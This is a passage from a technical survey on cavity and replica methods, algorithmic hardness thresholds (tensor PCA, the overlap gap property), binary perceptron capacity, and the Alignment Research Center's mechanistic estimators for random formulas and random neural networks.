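AMP stores one number uᵢ per coordinate as its current guess. For p = 3, each step computes

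uᵢ′ = Σ Yᵢⱼₖuⱼuₖ, summed over j and k.

AMP adds the same two refinements as in the SK model, a nonlinear function and a reaction term, but its limitation can be seen without them. Suppose the current guess has entries ±1 and correlation c with x. The signal then contributes L(cn)² to each coordinate, with the correct sign, while the noise contributes a random amount of order n. The new correlation is therefore about Lnc², as long as this is small. A random guess has c of about n^(−1/2) by chance, so one step gives a correlation of about L, which improves on the guess only if L is well above n^(−1/2).

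With n = 10,000 and L = 0.003, the first step contributes a correlation of 0.003, less than the 0.01 that a random vector has by chance. But a single step from a guess with correlation 0.5 would raise the correlation to about 0.99, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding a good starting point.

Tensor unfolding finds one by rearranging the n³ numbers into a matrix M, with one row for each i and one column for each pair (j, k), and computing the leading eigenvector of MMᵀ. The signal contributes an eigenvalue of L²n³. Each off-diagonal entry of MMᵀ also contains a sum of n² random products, and together these sums shift the eigenvalues by about n^(3/2). The signal therefore stands out once L is well above n^(−3/4). Anyone who treated AMP's failure as evidence of hardness would have overestimated the necessary signal by a factor of n^(1/4) for p = 3 and √n for p = 4.

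Sum-of-squares is a hierarchy of convex relaxations that track the moments, up to a chosen order, of a hypothetical distribution over solutions. It succeeds at the same signal strength as unfolding and provably fails below n^(−p/4). This failure is the main evidence that the remaining gap to exhaustive search is real.

### The Kikuchi hierarchy

Unfolding works because it treats each product xⱼxₖ as an unknown of its own. Wein and colleagues turned this idea into a general repair of the physics approach. The Bethe free energy is the first level of a hierarchy of Kikuchi free energies, the same kind of cluster approximation as on lattices. Their algorithm stores a number u(S) for every set S of ℓ coordinates, as an estimate of the product of the signs in S. If exactly p coordinates belong to one of two sets S and T but not to both, the corresponding entry of Y is a noisy measurement of the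 product of their two unknowns. The update is

u(S) ← Σ Y(S△T) u(T),

where S△T denotes those p coordinates and the sum runs over all such sets T. Repeating it finds the leading eigenvector of a large matrix, from which a second eigenvector calculation extracts x.

For p = 4 and ℓ = 2, the unknowns are pairs. Each pair receives about n²/2 measurements, so the signal contributes an eigenvalue of about Ln²/2, while the noise contributes one of order n. The signal's eigenvalue dominates once L is well above 1/n, which equals n^(−p/4). The large matrix also appears, approximately, among the second derivatives of the Kikuchi free energy at the uninformative fixed point. The physicists' test of whether that point is stable therefore leads to the sum-of-squares threshold when the free energy includes larger groups.

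Larger sets make weaker signals detectable, but the running time grows like n^O(ℓ), where ℓ is the set size. For p = 4, making the sets four times as large halves the necessary signal. Wein and colleagues proved that for even p this trade-off matches the one for sum-of-squares up to logarithmic factors. For odd p they proved it only for a related algorithm. They conjecture that both hierarchies achieve the best possible trade-off for a broad class of problems with hidden signals.

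### The overlap gap property

For optimisation problems without a hidden signal, the geometry of the solutions can rule out classes of algorithms. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two near-optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance, and both kinds of pair exist. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) traces the idea to work on random k-SAT by Achlioptas and Ricci-Tersenghi and by Mézard, Mora and Zecchina.

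The property is an obstacle for stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input does. If we replace the random ingredients of an instance a few at a time until the instance is entirely new, the output of a stable algorithm moves in small steps. In many problems the gap also holds between solutions of different instances along this path, and solutions of the first and last instances are far apart. If the algorithm solved every instance, its output would at some point be at an intermediate distance from where it started, which the gap forbids. The algorithm must therefore fail on at least one instance. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020) uses this property to study low-degree polynomials, which are algorithms whose outputs are polynomials of limited degree in the input data.

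The resulting limits often match what the best known algorithms achieve. In a random graph where every vertex has d neighbours, the largest independent set contains about 2(ln d)/d of the vertices for large d, and a greedy algorithm finds one half that size. Gamarnik, in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, explains that no algorithm can do better if it uses only information within a fixed distance of each vertex. This limit applies to graph neural networks with any fixed number of layers, regardless of how they are trained. It is only a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better.

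XORSAT also has the overlap gap property, and for years it was the only easy problem known to have it. Researchers mostly attributed this exception to XORSAT's algebraic structure. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) then showed that finding the shortest path between two vertices of a random graph is another exception, even though it has no special algebraic structure. If two near-shortest paths shared, for example, half of their edges, they would create a short cycle near one of the endpoints, and such cycles are rare. Near-shortest paths therefore share either almost none of their edges or all of them. Standard algorithms nevertheless find a shortest path quickly. Li and Schramm also showed that a polynomial of degree about log n/log log n identifies the edges of near-shortest paths with probability close to 1.

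Clustering can also be a misleading sign of hardness in noisy optimisation problems. *The maximum-average subtensor problem* (Erba, Kupferschmid and colleagues, 2025) studies the search for a small block of a large random matrix or tensor with the highest possible average. For symmetric matrices, typical blocks become isolated from one another once their average exceeds 71% of the maximum, a kind of clustering that physicists had long expected to make a problem hard. Yet a greedy procedure reaches 94% of the maximum. Other researchers used a branching version of the overlap gap property, which considers whole trees of solutions, to prove that no algorithm in a class of stable and online methods does better. The same kind of isolation led to wrong predictions about the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron with weights of ±1.

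### Noise and restricted classes of algorithms

The usual defence of these predictions is that they apply only to algorithms that tolerate noise, which fits XORSAT well. If 1% of the right-hand sides are wrong, a sum of 300 equations is correct with probability 50.1%, so elimination does little better than random guessing. Recovering a hidden solution from such noisy equations is the problem of learning parity with noise, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

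The defence also covers lattice reduction, a method for finding short integer combinations of given vectors. On some noiseless problems it recovers a hidden structure that the standard methods miss. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song, Wein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which it beats even sum-of-squares. The conjecture about the two hierarchies needs at least a condition that excludes such noiseless cases.

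On tensor PCA, the mistake was to treat algorithms that store one number per coordinate as representative of all efficient algorithms. Noise does not explain AMP's failure, since unfolding succeeds under the same noise. The Kikuchi hierarchy corrects the mistake, but Wein and colleagues designed it after the better threshold was already known from unfolding and sum-of-squares. Its agreement with that threshold is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

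A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can cross one of these barriers would imply that P differs from NP, so the evidence has to come from restricted classes of algorithms. Conjectures about worst-case inputs are a poor substitute because they don't directly concern random instances, and they can be false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time in the worst case, and reported that Lean had verified the result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it has no practical effect for now. Szeider also confirms that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, for a weaker but still subexponential bound. If the result holds, every lower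 bound that assumed the hypothesis loses its justification.

The shortest-path problem is harder to dismiss as an exception. Li and Schramm point out that stable algorithms are poorly suited to problems whose near-optimal solutions change completely after a small change to the input, so ruling them out is little evidence against other methods. Considering only stable algorithms makes more sense when the goal is to find a hidden signal, because the signal survives small changes to the data. They also note that earlier proofs for low-degree polynomials ruled out only algorithms that almost never fail, although an algorithm that works half the time would be good enough in practice.

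Brice Huang and Mark Sellke partly closed this gap two months later. If the overlap gap property fails with probability f(n), their argument can in some problems, such as finding large independent sets in sparse random graphs, rule out even a constant chance of success for polynomials of degree well below log(1/f(n)). For shortest paths, f(n) shrinks only like a power of 1/log n, so the argument could at best exclude degrees below about log log n, far less than the degree of Li and Schramm's successful polynomial.

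## Perceptron capacity and the volume of solutions

Isolated solutions also led to a wrong inference about the perceptron, a model of a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its n inputs xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum. Training it means finding weights that give the right output, +1 or −1, on each of m examples.

In the random version, the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and each label is a fair coin flip. The labels have no relation to the inputs, so the perceptron can only memorise them. Let α = m/n. The capacity is the value of α below which suitable weights almost always exist and above which they almost never do.

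For each example, define the score

s = (y/√n) Σ xᵢwᵢ,

where y is the label. The perceptron is right when s is positive. The inputs are symmetric about zero, so multiplying them by y leaves their distribution unchanged, and one can assume that every label is +1. Only the direction of w affects the signs, so spherical weights, meaning weight vectors with squared length n, cover every case. Let V be the fraction of this sphere on which all m scores are positive.

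Any fixed w classifies each example correctly with probability 1/2, so the average of V over data sets is 2⁻ᵐ. This annealed value is positive for every m and does not indicate a capacity.

### Cover's count

For spherical weights, an exact count gives the capacity without any cavity calculation. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, fixed the inputs and counted the labellings that some perceptron can produce. The only condition is that any n of the inputs are linearly independent. Let C(m, n) be the number of such labellings, and add one more input. Every old labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if one of its separating planes can pass through the new point, and a plane that has to do so has one free weight fewer. Hence

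C(m + 1, n) = C(m, n) + C(m, n − 1),

which gives

C(m, n) = 2 Σ (m−1 choose i), with i running from 0 to n − 1.

Dividing this count by the 2ᵐ possible labellings gives the probability that the perceptron can realize a random one. This probability equals the chance that m − 1 coin tosses produce at most n − 1 heads. At m = 2n it is exactly 1/2. With 100 weights, the probability is 93% for 180 examples and 9% for 220, and the transition sharpens as n grows. The capacity is therefore α = 2.

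Cover's formula does not give the volume V, and the argument does not carry over to weights restricted to ±1.

### Gardner's volume by the cavity method

Physicists had usually fixed the weights of a neural network and studied how the states of its neurons fluctuate. In 1987 Elizabeth Gardner instead fixed the examples and let the weights vary. The examples are then the disorder, like the couplings in the SK model, and the weights are the spins. A weight vector counts as 1 if it classifies every example correctly and 0 otherwise, so log Z is the log-volume of the solutions. Gardner calculated it with replicas, and Mézard's *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) rederived the result with the cavity method.

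The calculation first adds an example. Let w be a random solution for the existing examples and write ⟨wᵢ⟩ for the average of wᵢ over all solutions. On the new example, the score has mean

h = (1/√n) Σ xᵢ⟨wᵢ⟩.

As with the field on a new spin in the SK model, the score's variance is 1 − q as long as different weights are only weakly correlated. Here q = (1/n) Σ ⟨wᵢ⟩² is the overlap between two random solutions. So

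s is Gaussian with mean h and variance 1 − q. (independence presumed)

The share of solutions that also classify the new example correctly is Φ(h/√(1 − q)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Across new examples, h is Gaussian with variance q.

The second step adds a weight w₀ to determine q. This shifts the score on each old example slightly, which matters only for scores near zero. Let F be the derivative of log Φ(h/√(1 − q)) with respect to h. The examples together push the new weight with a field H, the sum of x₀F/√n over all of them. If scores on different examples are also nearly independent, H is Gaussian with variance

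r = α E[F²]. (independence presumed)

The length constraint sets the mean square of a weight to 1, so a spherical weight fluctuates with variance 1 − q, and the field gives it a mean of (1 − q)H. Squaring and averaging gives q = (1 − q)²r, or

q = αB(q), with B(q) = (1 − q) E[(φ(u)/Φ(u))²] and u = z√(q/(1 − q)),

where φ is the standard normal density and z a standard Gaussian variable.

As the number of examples grows, q rises, and at capacity the solutions shrink to a single direction with q = 1. In that limit, (1 − q)(φ/Φ)² tends to zero for positive z, because those examples already fit, and to z² for negative z. Its average is half of E[z²], so B tends to 1/2 and the equation gives α = 2, which agrees with Cover's result.

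The growth rate of the volume is

(1/n) log V = ½ log(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)) + α E[log Φ(u)].

At q = 1/2, B is about 0.596, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.84. Φ(u) is then uniform between 0 and 1, so its logarithm averages −1 and the growth rate is −0.686. The annealed rate is −α log 2, or −0.582. With 100 weights, the average volume is therefore about 30,000 times the typical one.

Mézard's derivation shows that replica symmetry here amounts to assuming weak correlations between weights and between scores. Both assumptions are plausible for spherical weights because the set of solutions is convex, apart from the constraint on length. If two weight vectors classify every example correctly, any weighted average of them does too, so the solutions cannot split into clusters. Maria Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi used this convexity to prove that the predicted capacity is correct, including when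 every score must exceed a margin κ ≥ 0.

### Weights of plus or minus one

If each weight must be +1 or −1, the solutions are corners of a cube and convexity no longer helps. The calculation changes in only one place. Under a field H, a weight that can only be ±1 has mean tanh(H), so the equations become

q = E[tanh²(√r z)] and r = αB(q)/(1 − q)².

The predicted growth rate of the number of solutions is

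G(α) = E[log(2 cosh(√r z))] − r(1 − q)/2 + α E[log Φ(u)].

Gardner and Bernard Derrida first looked for the capacity where q reaches 1, as for spherical weights. When r is large, r(1 − q)² tends to 2/π. Setting this limit equal to αB(q) = α/2 gives α = 4/π, about 1.27. This is impossible because the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ, so almost no data set with α > 1 has a solution.

Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, found the right criterion, which is that capacity is reached when G(α) falls to zero. This happens at α ≈ 0.833, far below the point where q reaches 1. There, q is only about 0.56, so two random solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights.

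As in the SK model, the entropy becomes negative past this point, which shows that the replica symmetric solution is wrong there. The de Almeida–Thouless test would not have detected the error, because that solution stays locally stable up to α ≈ 1.015. Krauth and Mézard supported the new value with a one-step replica symmetry breaking solution in which each cluster is a single configuration. They did not prove this solution correct, but it agreed well with simulations. For α = 10 it predicted a best possible margin of −1.508, and simulations gave −1.52 ± 0.02.

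They also made a simple geometric estimate of when the spherical region, of volume V, becomes too small to contain a corner of the cube. For Gaussian inputs, one can make part of this rigorous. Applying the same random rotation to all the examples does not change their distribution or V, but it moves the region to a random position relative to the cube. Each of the 2ⁿ corners then lies inside with probability V, so the expected number inside is 2ⁿV. This becomes exponentially small once (1/n) log V is below −log 2, which happens at α ≈ 0.847 according to the formula for spherical weights. By Markov's inequality, the capacity is at most this value.

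The estimate of 0.847 is only 1.6% too high, whereas averaging over all data gives 1. Fixing the shape of the region removes most of the fluctuations that inflate the average, but a few unusual rotations still place many corners inside it. *A note on the capacity of the Binary perceptron* (Altschuler and Tikhomirov, 2024) lowered the unconditional upper bound to the same value, from the 0.996 proved in the late 1990s.

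### Proving the value 0.833

The ordinary second-moment method fails here for much the same reason as it does for k-SAT. The centre of the solutions, ⟨w⟩, is not at the origin and depends on the data. Rare data sets with an unusual ⟨w⟩ dominate both the first and second moments.

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, dealt with this by first running approximate message passing (AMP) on the data for a fixed number of steps, which approximates the centre. Conditional on the AMP output, the remaining randomness in the data is still Gaussian. Ding and Sun then counted only solutions at prescribed angles to the AMP vectors. This restriction is allowed because a lower bound only requires showing that some solutions exist.

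For the restricted count, the second moment depends on one number λ, which measures how much two solutions resemble each other beyond their common centre. The proof requires an explicit function of λ to be negative everywhere except at λ = 0, where the solutions are otherwise unrelated, and at λ = 1, where they coincide. Ding and Sun supported this condition with ordinary numerical integration. If the condition holds, the probability that solutions exist stays above some positive constant for every α below 0.833. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (Xu, 2019) proved a sharp-threshold theorem for ±1 inputs, which Nakajima and Sun later extended to Gaussian inputs. This theorem raises the probability to nearly 1.

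An upper bound has to account for every solution, so it cannot use the same restriction. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, instead reverses the order and chooses the centre before the data. The TAP equations for the perceptron relate the centre to a second vector that describes the scores. Huang first picks these two vectors so that their entries have the predicted distributions, then draws Gaussian data conditional on the vectors satisfying the TAP equations. The equations are linear in the data when the vectors are fixed, so the data remain Gaussian after conditioning. Calculating the expected number of solutions in this planted model requires maximising a function of only two variables.

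Results for planted data carry over to ordinary data if the TAP equations nearly always have exactly one relevant solution. Huang proved this uniqueness for slightly perturbed equations. A data set with several such solutions could arise from several planted pairs, but AMP, started the same way each time, can find only one of them. Since AMP finds the planted pair with probability exponentially close to 1, data sets with several solutions must be rare. The remaining condition was that the two-variable function is never positive, which Huang could verify near its maximum but not over the whole plane.

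*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, July 2026) gave a computer-assisted proof of both conditions. Combined with the theorems of Ding and Sun, Huang, and Nakajima and Sun, the proof places the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for both Gaussian and ±1 inputs. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work. The proof checks thousands of inequalities using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it.

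For Huang's condition, a change of coordinates first maps the infinite plane onto a bounded region. The function is exactly zero at its maximum, so rounding would make it impossible to determine the sign there. Shmalo therefore proves that, near that point, an upper bound on the function is concave along every ray from it. The arguments that reduce the two conditions to finite lists of inequalities are ordinary proofs on paper. Interval arithmetic can't detect a wrong formula, but separate numerical checks revealed two such errors during the work, one of them a reversed sign.

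*Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (Nakajima, 2025) proves, without a computer, a related step that was previously numerical: the two equations for q and r have exactly one solution when α < 4/π and none when α ≥ 4/π. The cavity calculation therefore involves no choice between solutions, although it stops describing actual weights at α ≈ 0.833.

### Isolated solutions

In a typical solution, flipping a single weight misclassifies many examples. Each weight enters every score, and flipping it changes each score by about 2/√n in a random direction. The number of scores this close to zero is of order √n. With 10,000 weights and 8,000 examples, the cavity distribution of the scores implies that one flip misclassifies more than 80 examples on average. If these failures were independent, the probability that a given flip causes none would be below e⁻⁸⁰, so it would be very unlikely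 that any of the 10,000 possible flips gives another solution. In k-SAT, by contrast, many variables can be flipped without violating a clause.

Flipping more weights does not help while the flipped fraction δ is small. The scores move by about 2√δ, so the log-probability that all examples stay satisfied is about −c√δ n for some constant c. The number of ways to choose the flips grows only like exp(δ log(1/δ) n), which is too slow to make up for the low probability.

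Shmalo's proof contains a rigorous form of this comparison. At the capacity, with ι = 1 − λ, the growth rate of the number of pairs of nearby solutions in Ding and Sun's calculation is at most

(ι/2) log(1/ι) + 1.284ι − 0.444√ι,

which is negative for every ι up to 0.018.

Mathematicians have proved that typical solutions are isolated in the symmetric binary perceptron, which requires the absolute value of each score to be at most some constant κ. Reversing every weight turns one solution into another, so the solution set is centred at the origin and the ordinary moment method works. The capacity, about 1.82 for κ = 1, is the density at which the expected number of solutions falls to one. Below capacity, as Erba and colleagues describe, typical solutions lie at distances proportional to n from one another. By the usual rule about clustering, no efficient algorithm should be able to find one.

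### Dense regions

Yet efficient algorithms do find solutions. In 2006 Alfredo Braunstein and Riccardo Zecchina trained binary perceptrons with a message-passing algorithm, and simpler methods later succeeded too. Carlo Baldassi, Zecchina and co-authors proposed an explanation in 2015. They gave more weight to solutions with many others nearby, rather than weighting all solutions equally. This revealed dense regions that contain too small a share of all solutions, an exponentially small one, to show up in the ordinary count.

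Margins help explain how both kinds of solution can exist. Suppose the inputs are ±1 and n = 10,000. One flip then changes every score by 0.02, so a weight vector whose scores are all at least 0.02 remains a solution after any single flip. With a larger margin, there are exponentially many ways to change a small fraction of the weights and still classify every example correctly. For densities below 0.833, the theory of Krauth and Mézard predicts that solutions with some positive margin exist. They are exponentially rarer than solutions with no margin, so a random solution almost never has a positive margin.

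Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly proved part of this picture for the symmetric perceptron in 2021. When the number of examples per weight is small enough, nearly all solutions are isolated, but a rare connected cluster of solutions extends across almost the whole cube, and an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it with high probability.

The cavity calculation was correct about the capacity, the number of solutions and the isolation of typical ones. The mistake was to expect trained solutions to be isolated too, since training does not pick solutions uniformly at random. A trained solution can differ greatly from a typical one even when both classify every example correctly. In the example with 10,000 weights, flipping one weight of a typical solution would misclassify more than 80 examples, while flipping one weight of a solution with a small margin would misclassify none. An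 estimate for trained weights therefore has to use the distribution that training produces, or one close to it.

Straziota, Baldassi and colleagues (2025) compared two such distributions in *Generative diffusion for perceptron problems*. Their sampler starts with no information about the weights and gradually settles on one vector. At each step, AMP estimates the average of the remaining distribution, and the sampler moves in that direction with some added noise. The replica method predicts that the sampler fails for the uniform distribution over solutions. AMP follows an estimate that has low overlap with the vector being sampled and misses the correct estimate, which has higher overlap.

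They then multiplied each solution's weight by a positive power of every score, which penalises scores near zero and favours solutions with room around them. For this distribution, the predicted limit of the sampler is α ≈ 0.65, well below the capacity of 0.833. With this change in weighting, the same kind of calculation that describes the isolated solutions also describes accessible ones.

Choosing the weighting in advance is harder. Erba and colleagues note that nobody has an analytic value for the constraint density at which efficient algorithms stop working on the binary perceptron, which makes it hard to test whether the dense regions explain the algorithms' success. It is also unclear which rare groups of solutions an algorithm can reach, or how to find such groups systematically in other problems.

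## Estimating random formulas and random neural networks without sampling

The volume of perceptron solutions that Gardner calculated is also the volume of an intersection of random half-spaces, since each example excludes half of the sphere. Gardner's calculation gives the growth rate of this volume for a typical data set as n goes to infinity. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the volume as a test problem for heuristic estimators, but estimates it for a particular set of half-spaces. ARC compares the estimator's error with that of random sampling, which draws points on the sphere and counts how many lie in all the half-spaces. The same comparison works for any average over random inputs, including the average output of a neural network with known weights.

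### The matching sampling principle

Let c be a random instance, x a random input, and M(c, x) the output of some computation on both. The aim is to estimate the average of M(c, x) over x for the given c. Sampling runs the computation on N random inputs and averages the results. Its expected squared error is Var(M)/N, where the variance is over x. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that sampling never has an advantage. For random instances, it amounts to the claim that every computation M has an estimator with these properties:

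- It takes at most a constant times as long as N runs of M.
- Its squared error, averaged over instances, is at most the average of Var(M)/N.
- It is mechanistic.

The first two are precise, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It uses the word for an estimator that deduces its answer from the structure of the computation instead of extrapolating from sampled outputs. Suppose M takes n bits as input and a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0, but M returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs that someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator may check the same inputs, but without an argument that connects them to the rest, it has to keep the estimate of 0 for the others and return 100/2ⁿ.

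ARC imposes this restriction because it ultimately wants to estimate the probability of rare catastrophic outputs, which sampling would almost never find. If such an output requires three independent events, each with probability one in a million, about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which can then be multiplied. Observing the output itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

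If someone has trained or selected the parameters, the full principle also lets the estimator use an explanation of their structure, at most about as long as the parameters. For random instances, the estimator needs only the parameters, because they are independent draws from a known distribution, so no selection process has arranged them to produce an unusual average.

Some of a circuit's behavior can be coincidence that no explanation accounts for. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits and happens to return 1 on 49% of the 1,024 patterns of those bits. The only way to find this percentage is to evaluate the patterns. An estimator with time to evaluate 512 of them can assume an even split on the rest, which is only a little more accurate than sampling. This is why the principle only requires an estimator to match sampling. ARC expects an estimator that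 matches sampling in every case to do much better where there is structure to use.

### Deduction and projection

Deduction–projection estimators alternate between deduction steps, which carry out part of the computation exactly, and projection steps, which replace the result with a simpler approximation to keep the intermediate expressions from growing exponentially. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to three problems in which M is a product of random factors. For half-spaces, each factor is 1 if x lies in the corresponding half-space and 0 otherwise. For random 3-CNF formulas (random 3-SAT), each factor is 1 if the assignment x satisfies the corresponding clause and 0 otherwise, so the average of M is the fraction of assignments that are solutions. The third problem is the permanent of a random matrix.

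Two half-spaces are enough to show the steps. Let v₁ and v₂ be random unit vectors in n = 100 dimensions, let x be a standard Gaussian vector, and let half-space i contain the points with vᵢ·x ≥ 0. The best linear approximation to the first factor is

1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π).

Multiplying this by the second factor and averaging exactly over x gives

1/4 + ρ/(2π), where ρ = v₁·v₂.

The first term comes from presuming independence, and the second corrects for the angle between the vectors. Typically |ρ| is about 1/√n = 0.1. At ρ = 0.1 the true volume is 0.26594. The first term alone, 0.25, is about as accurate as an estimate from 770 random samples, while the corrected value, 0.26592, is about as accurate as one from 270 million. This case is unusually favourable, because the quadratic terms vanish and there is only one projection.

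For k half-spaces, ARC's algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and projects the product onto polynomials of degree d after each step. It uses the largest d for which nᵈ is at most N, so the approximation becomes more detailed as the sampling budget to be matched grows. The difficult part was doing these calculations in the available time, which ARC achieved by writing the polynomials in the Hermite basis, which suits Gaussian variables.

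The projection only needs to preserve the features of the running product that correlate with the factors still to come, because no others can affect the final average. Those factors are drawn at random from a known distribution, so one can calculate in advance which features matter most on average and keep them.

The two-clause formula from the first section shows how this works for 3-CNF. Let xᵢ be 1 for true and −1 for false. The first clause is 7/8 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/8 plus products of two or three variables, and the second is 7/8 + (−x₃ + x₄ + x₅)/8 plus similar products. A projection that keeps only the constant 7/8 gives the independence estimate of 24.5 again. Keeping the linear terms as well gives the exact count of 24, because x₃ has opposite signs in the two clauses, which subtracts 1/64 from the estimated fraction of satisfying assignments. The linear terms record each variable's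 bias toward true or false, much as BP's messages do. Higher-degree terms also record correlations within groups of variables, which ordinary BP messages leave out.

ARC reports that its methods match or outperform sampling on half-spaces and random 3-CNF formulas, up to logarithmic factors. They do worse on permanents. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum, over all n! ways of choosing one entry from each row and column, of the product of the chosen entries. Dividing by n! turns it into an average over random permutations.

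If the entries are independent random signs, it is trivial to match sampling. Different terms are uncorrelated, so an estimate of zero has a mean squared error of 1/n!, whereas N samples give an error of about 1/N. Sampling becomes competitive only when N is close to n!, and by then one could add up every term. If the entries are 0 or 1, terms that share entries are positively correlated and don't cancel, and ARC's method still falls well short of sampling.

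*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., December 2026) reports an estimator for random k-CNF formulas that is better than sampling by a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had conjectured that such an improvement is always possible. The squared error of sampling falls like 1/N, so its sum over N is infinite, and they conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always makes the corresponding sum finite. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified in Lean. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts queries to random functions, and makes the version about running time very likely false.

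The counterexample removes one way of making the matching sampling principle precise, but it does not affect the principle itself. If strict improvement had always been possible, researchers could have searched for estimators with that formal property and hoped they would be mechanistic. The property still would not have defined mechanistic estimators, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run the computation on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often have it too, and ARC does not count them as mechanistic.

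### Squared error and growth rates

ARC's standard and the cavity method's differ most when the quantity is extremely small. A random 3-CNF formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses has an expected satisfying fraction of (7/8)⁴⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. This first-moment estimate corresponds to about 8 million solutions among roughly 10³⁰ assignments. A billion random assignments would almost certainly include no solutions, so sampling would give an estimate of zero. An estimator that ignores the formula and returns zero therefore matches any feasible amount of sampling on a typical formula.

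If the true fraction is p, answering zero has a squared error of p², while N samples have an expected squared error of about p/N. Answering zero is therefore better until N reaches 1/p, which is more than 10²³. The principle averages the error over formulas, and rare formulas with many solutions raise the average of p² by a factor of several hundred. Even so, answering zero is better up to about 10²⁰ samples.

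The cavity method estimates (1/n) log Z, so zero would be a useless estimate of Z because its logarithm is minus infinity. However, the estimated growth rate can be correct to leading order while the count Z is far off. At n = 100, an error of 0.05 in (1/n) log Z changes Z by a factor of about 150. Even if the rate is exact in the limit, log Z can still be wrong by an amount of order √n. At this n, an error of √n = 10 in log Z changes Z by a factor of about 22,000.

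Sampling is harder to beat when p is not small. With 100 variables and only 10 clauses, the expected satisfying fraction is 0.26, and 10,000 samples would estimate it to within about 0.004. An error of 0.01 in the growth rate would multiply the estimate by e^(±1), moving it to 0.10 or 0.71.

Neither standard implies the other. An estimator could match sampling on random formulas near the satisfiability threshold without finding the growth rate that the cavity method predicts. ARC's standard is also limited for its intended use, because the catastrophic outputs that ARC cares about are rare, and sampling is easy to match on rare events. Tests on rare events have to measure the error relative to the event's probability.

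### Propagating cumulants through a random network

ARC's most complete result concerns random neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each hidden layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies an activation function, usually ReLU, to every entry of the result. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the paper, each layer has n neurons, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the input is a standard Gaussian vector.

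The goal is to estimate the network's average output over inputs for one given set of weights, known in spin glass theory as a quenched average. Averaging over the weights as well would always give zero, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive. The estimate therefore has to depend on the particular weights.

The algorithm, cumulant propagation, computes approximate cumulants of the neurons' values one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are means and second-order cumulants are covariances. The third-order cumulant of three variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Higher-order cumulants are similar, but with products of lower-order cumulants subtracted. For Gaussian variables, every cumulant above the second order is zero. A joint cumulant is also zero whenever its variables split into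 two independent groups, so dropping the higher cumulants is a form of the presumption of independence.

The weight matrices are easy to handle, because the cumulants of a weighted sum are weighted sums of cumulants. In the first layer, the covariance of neurons i and j before the activation function is

Σₖ WᵢₖWⱼₖ.

The covariance between two neurons is a sum of n terms with random signs and typical size 2/n, so it is of order 2/√n. Each neuron's variance is about 2, so their correlation is of order 1/√n, or about 0.06 at n = 256.

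For the activation function, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. Take two jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0, variance σ² and covariance C. After ReLU, their covariance is

C/4 + C²/(4πσ²) + … (higher cumulants presumed zero)

At a correlation of 1/16, the second term is 2% of the first. Each further power of C brings another factor of order 1/√n, so a wide network needs few terms for a given accuracy. In later layers, the values before ReLU are sums of many weakly dependent variables, so they are only approximately Gaussian. The third and higher cumulants measure the deviation from Gaussian and enter as further corrections.

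When the two neurons are the same, the correlation is 1 and the expansion does not improve with width. Its first term gives a variance of 0.25σ² after ReLU, while the correct value is 0.34σ² at any width. Such errors add up across a layer because squared weights are never negative, which is also why the TAP equations for the SK model need a reaction term. Wu and colleagues therefore compute quantities with repeated neurons separately, from expansions of powers of the activation function. When the maximum order is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order. In their experiments, the squared error stopped shrinking with width when they left out these two adjustments.

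Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ when the number of layers is fixed. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations, so the total is about n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the running time of cumulant propagation, both for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The basic version matches sampling's running time up to constants, provided that ε does not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², a version that stores the cumulants in factored form takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling. The experiments use ReLU networks, which neither theorem covers because ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe that both theorems can be extended.

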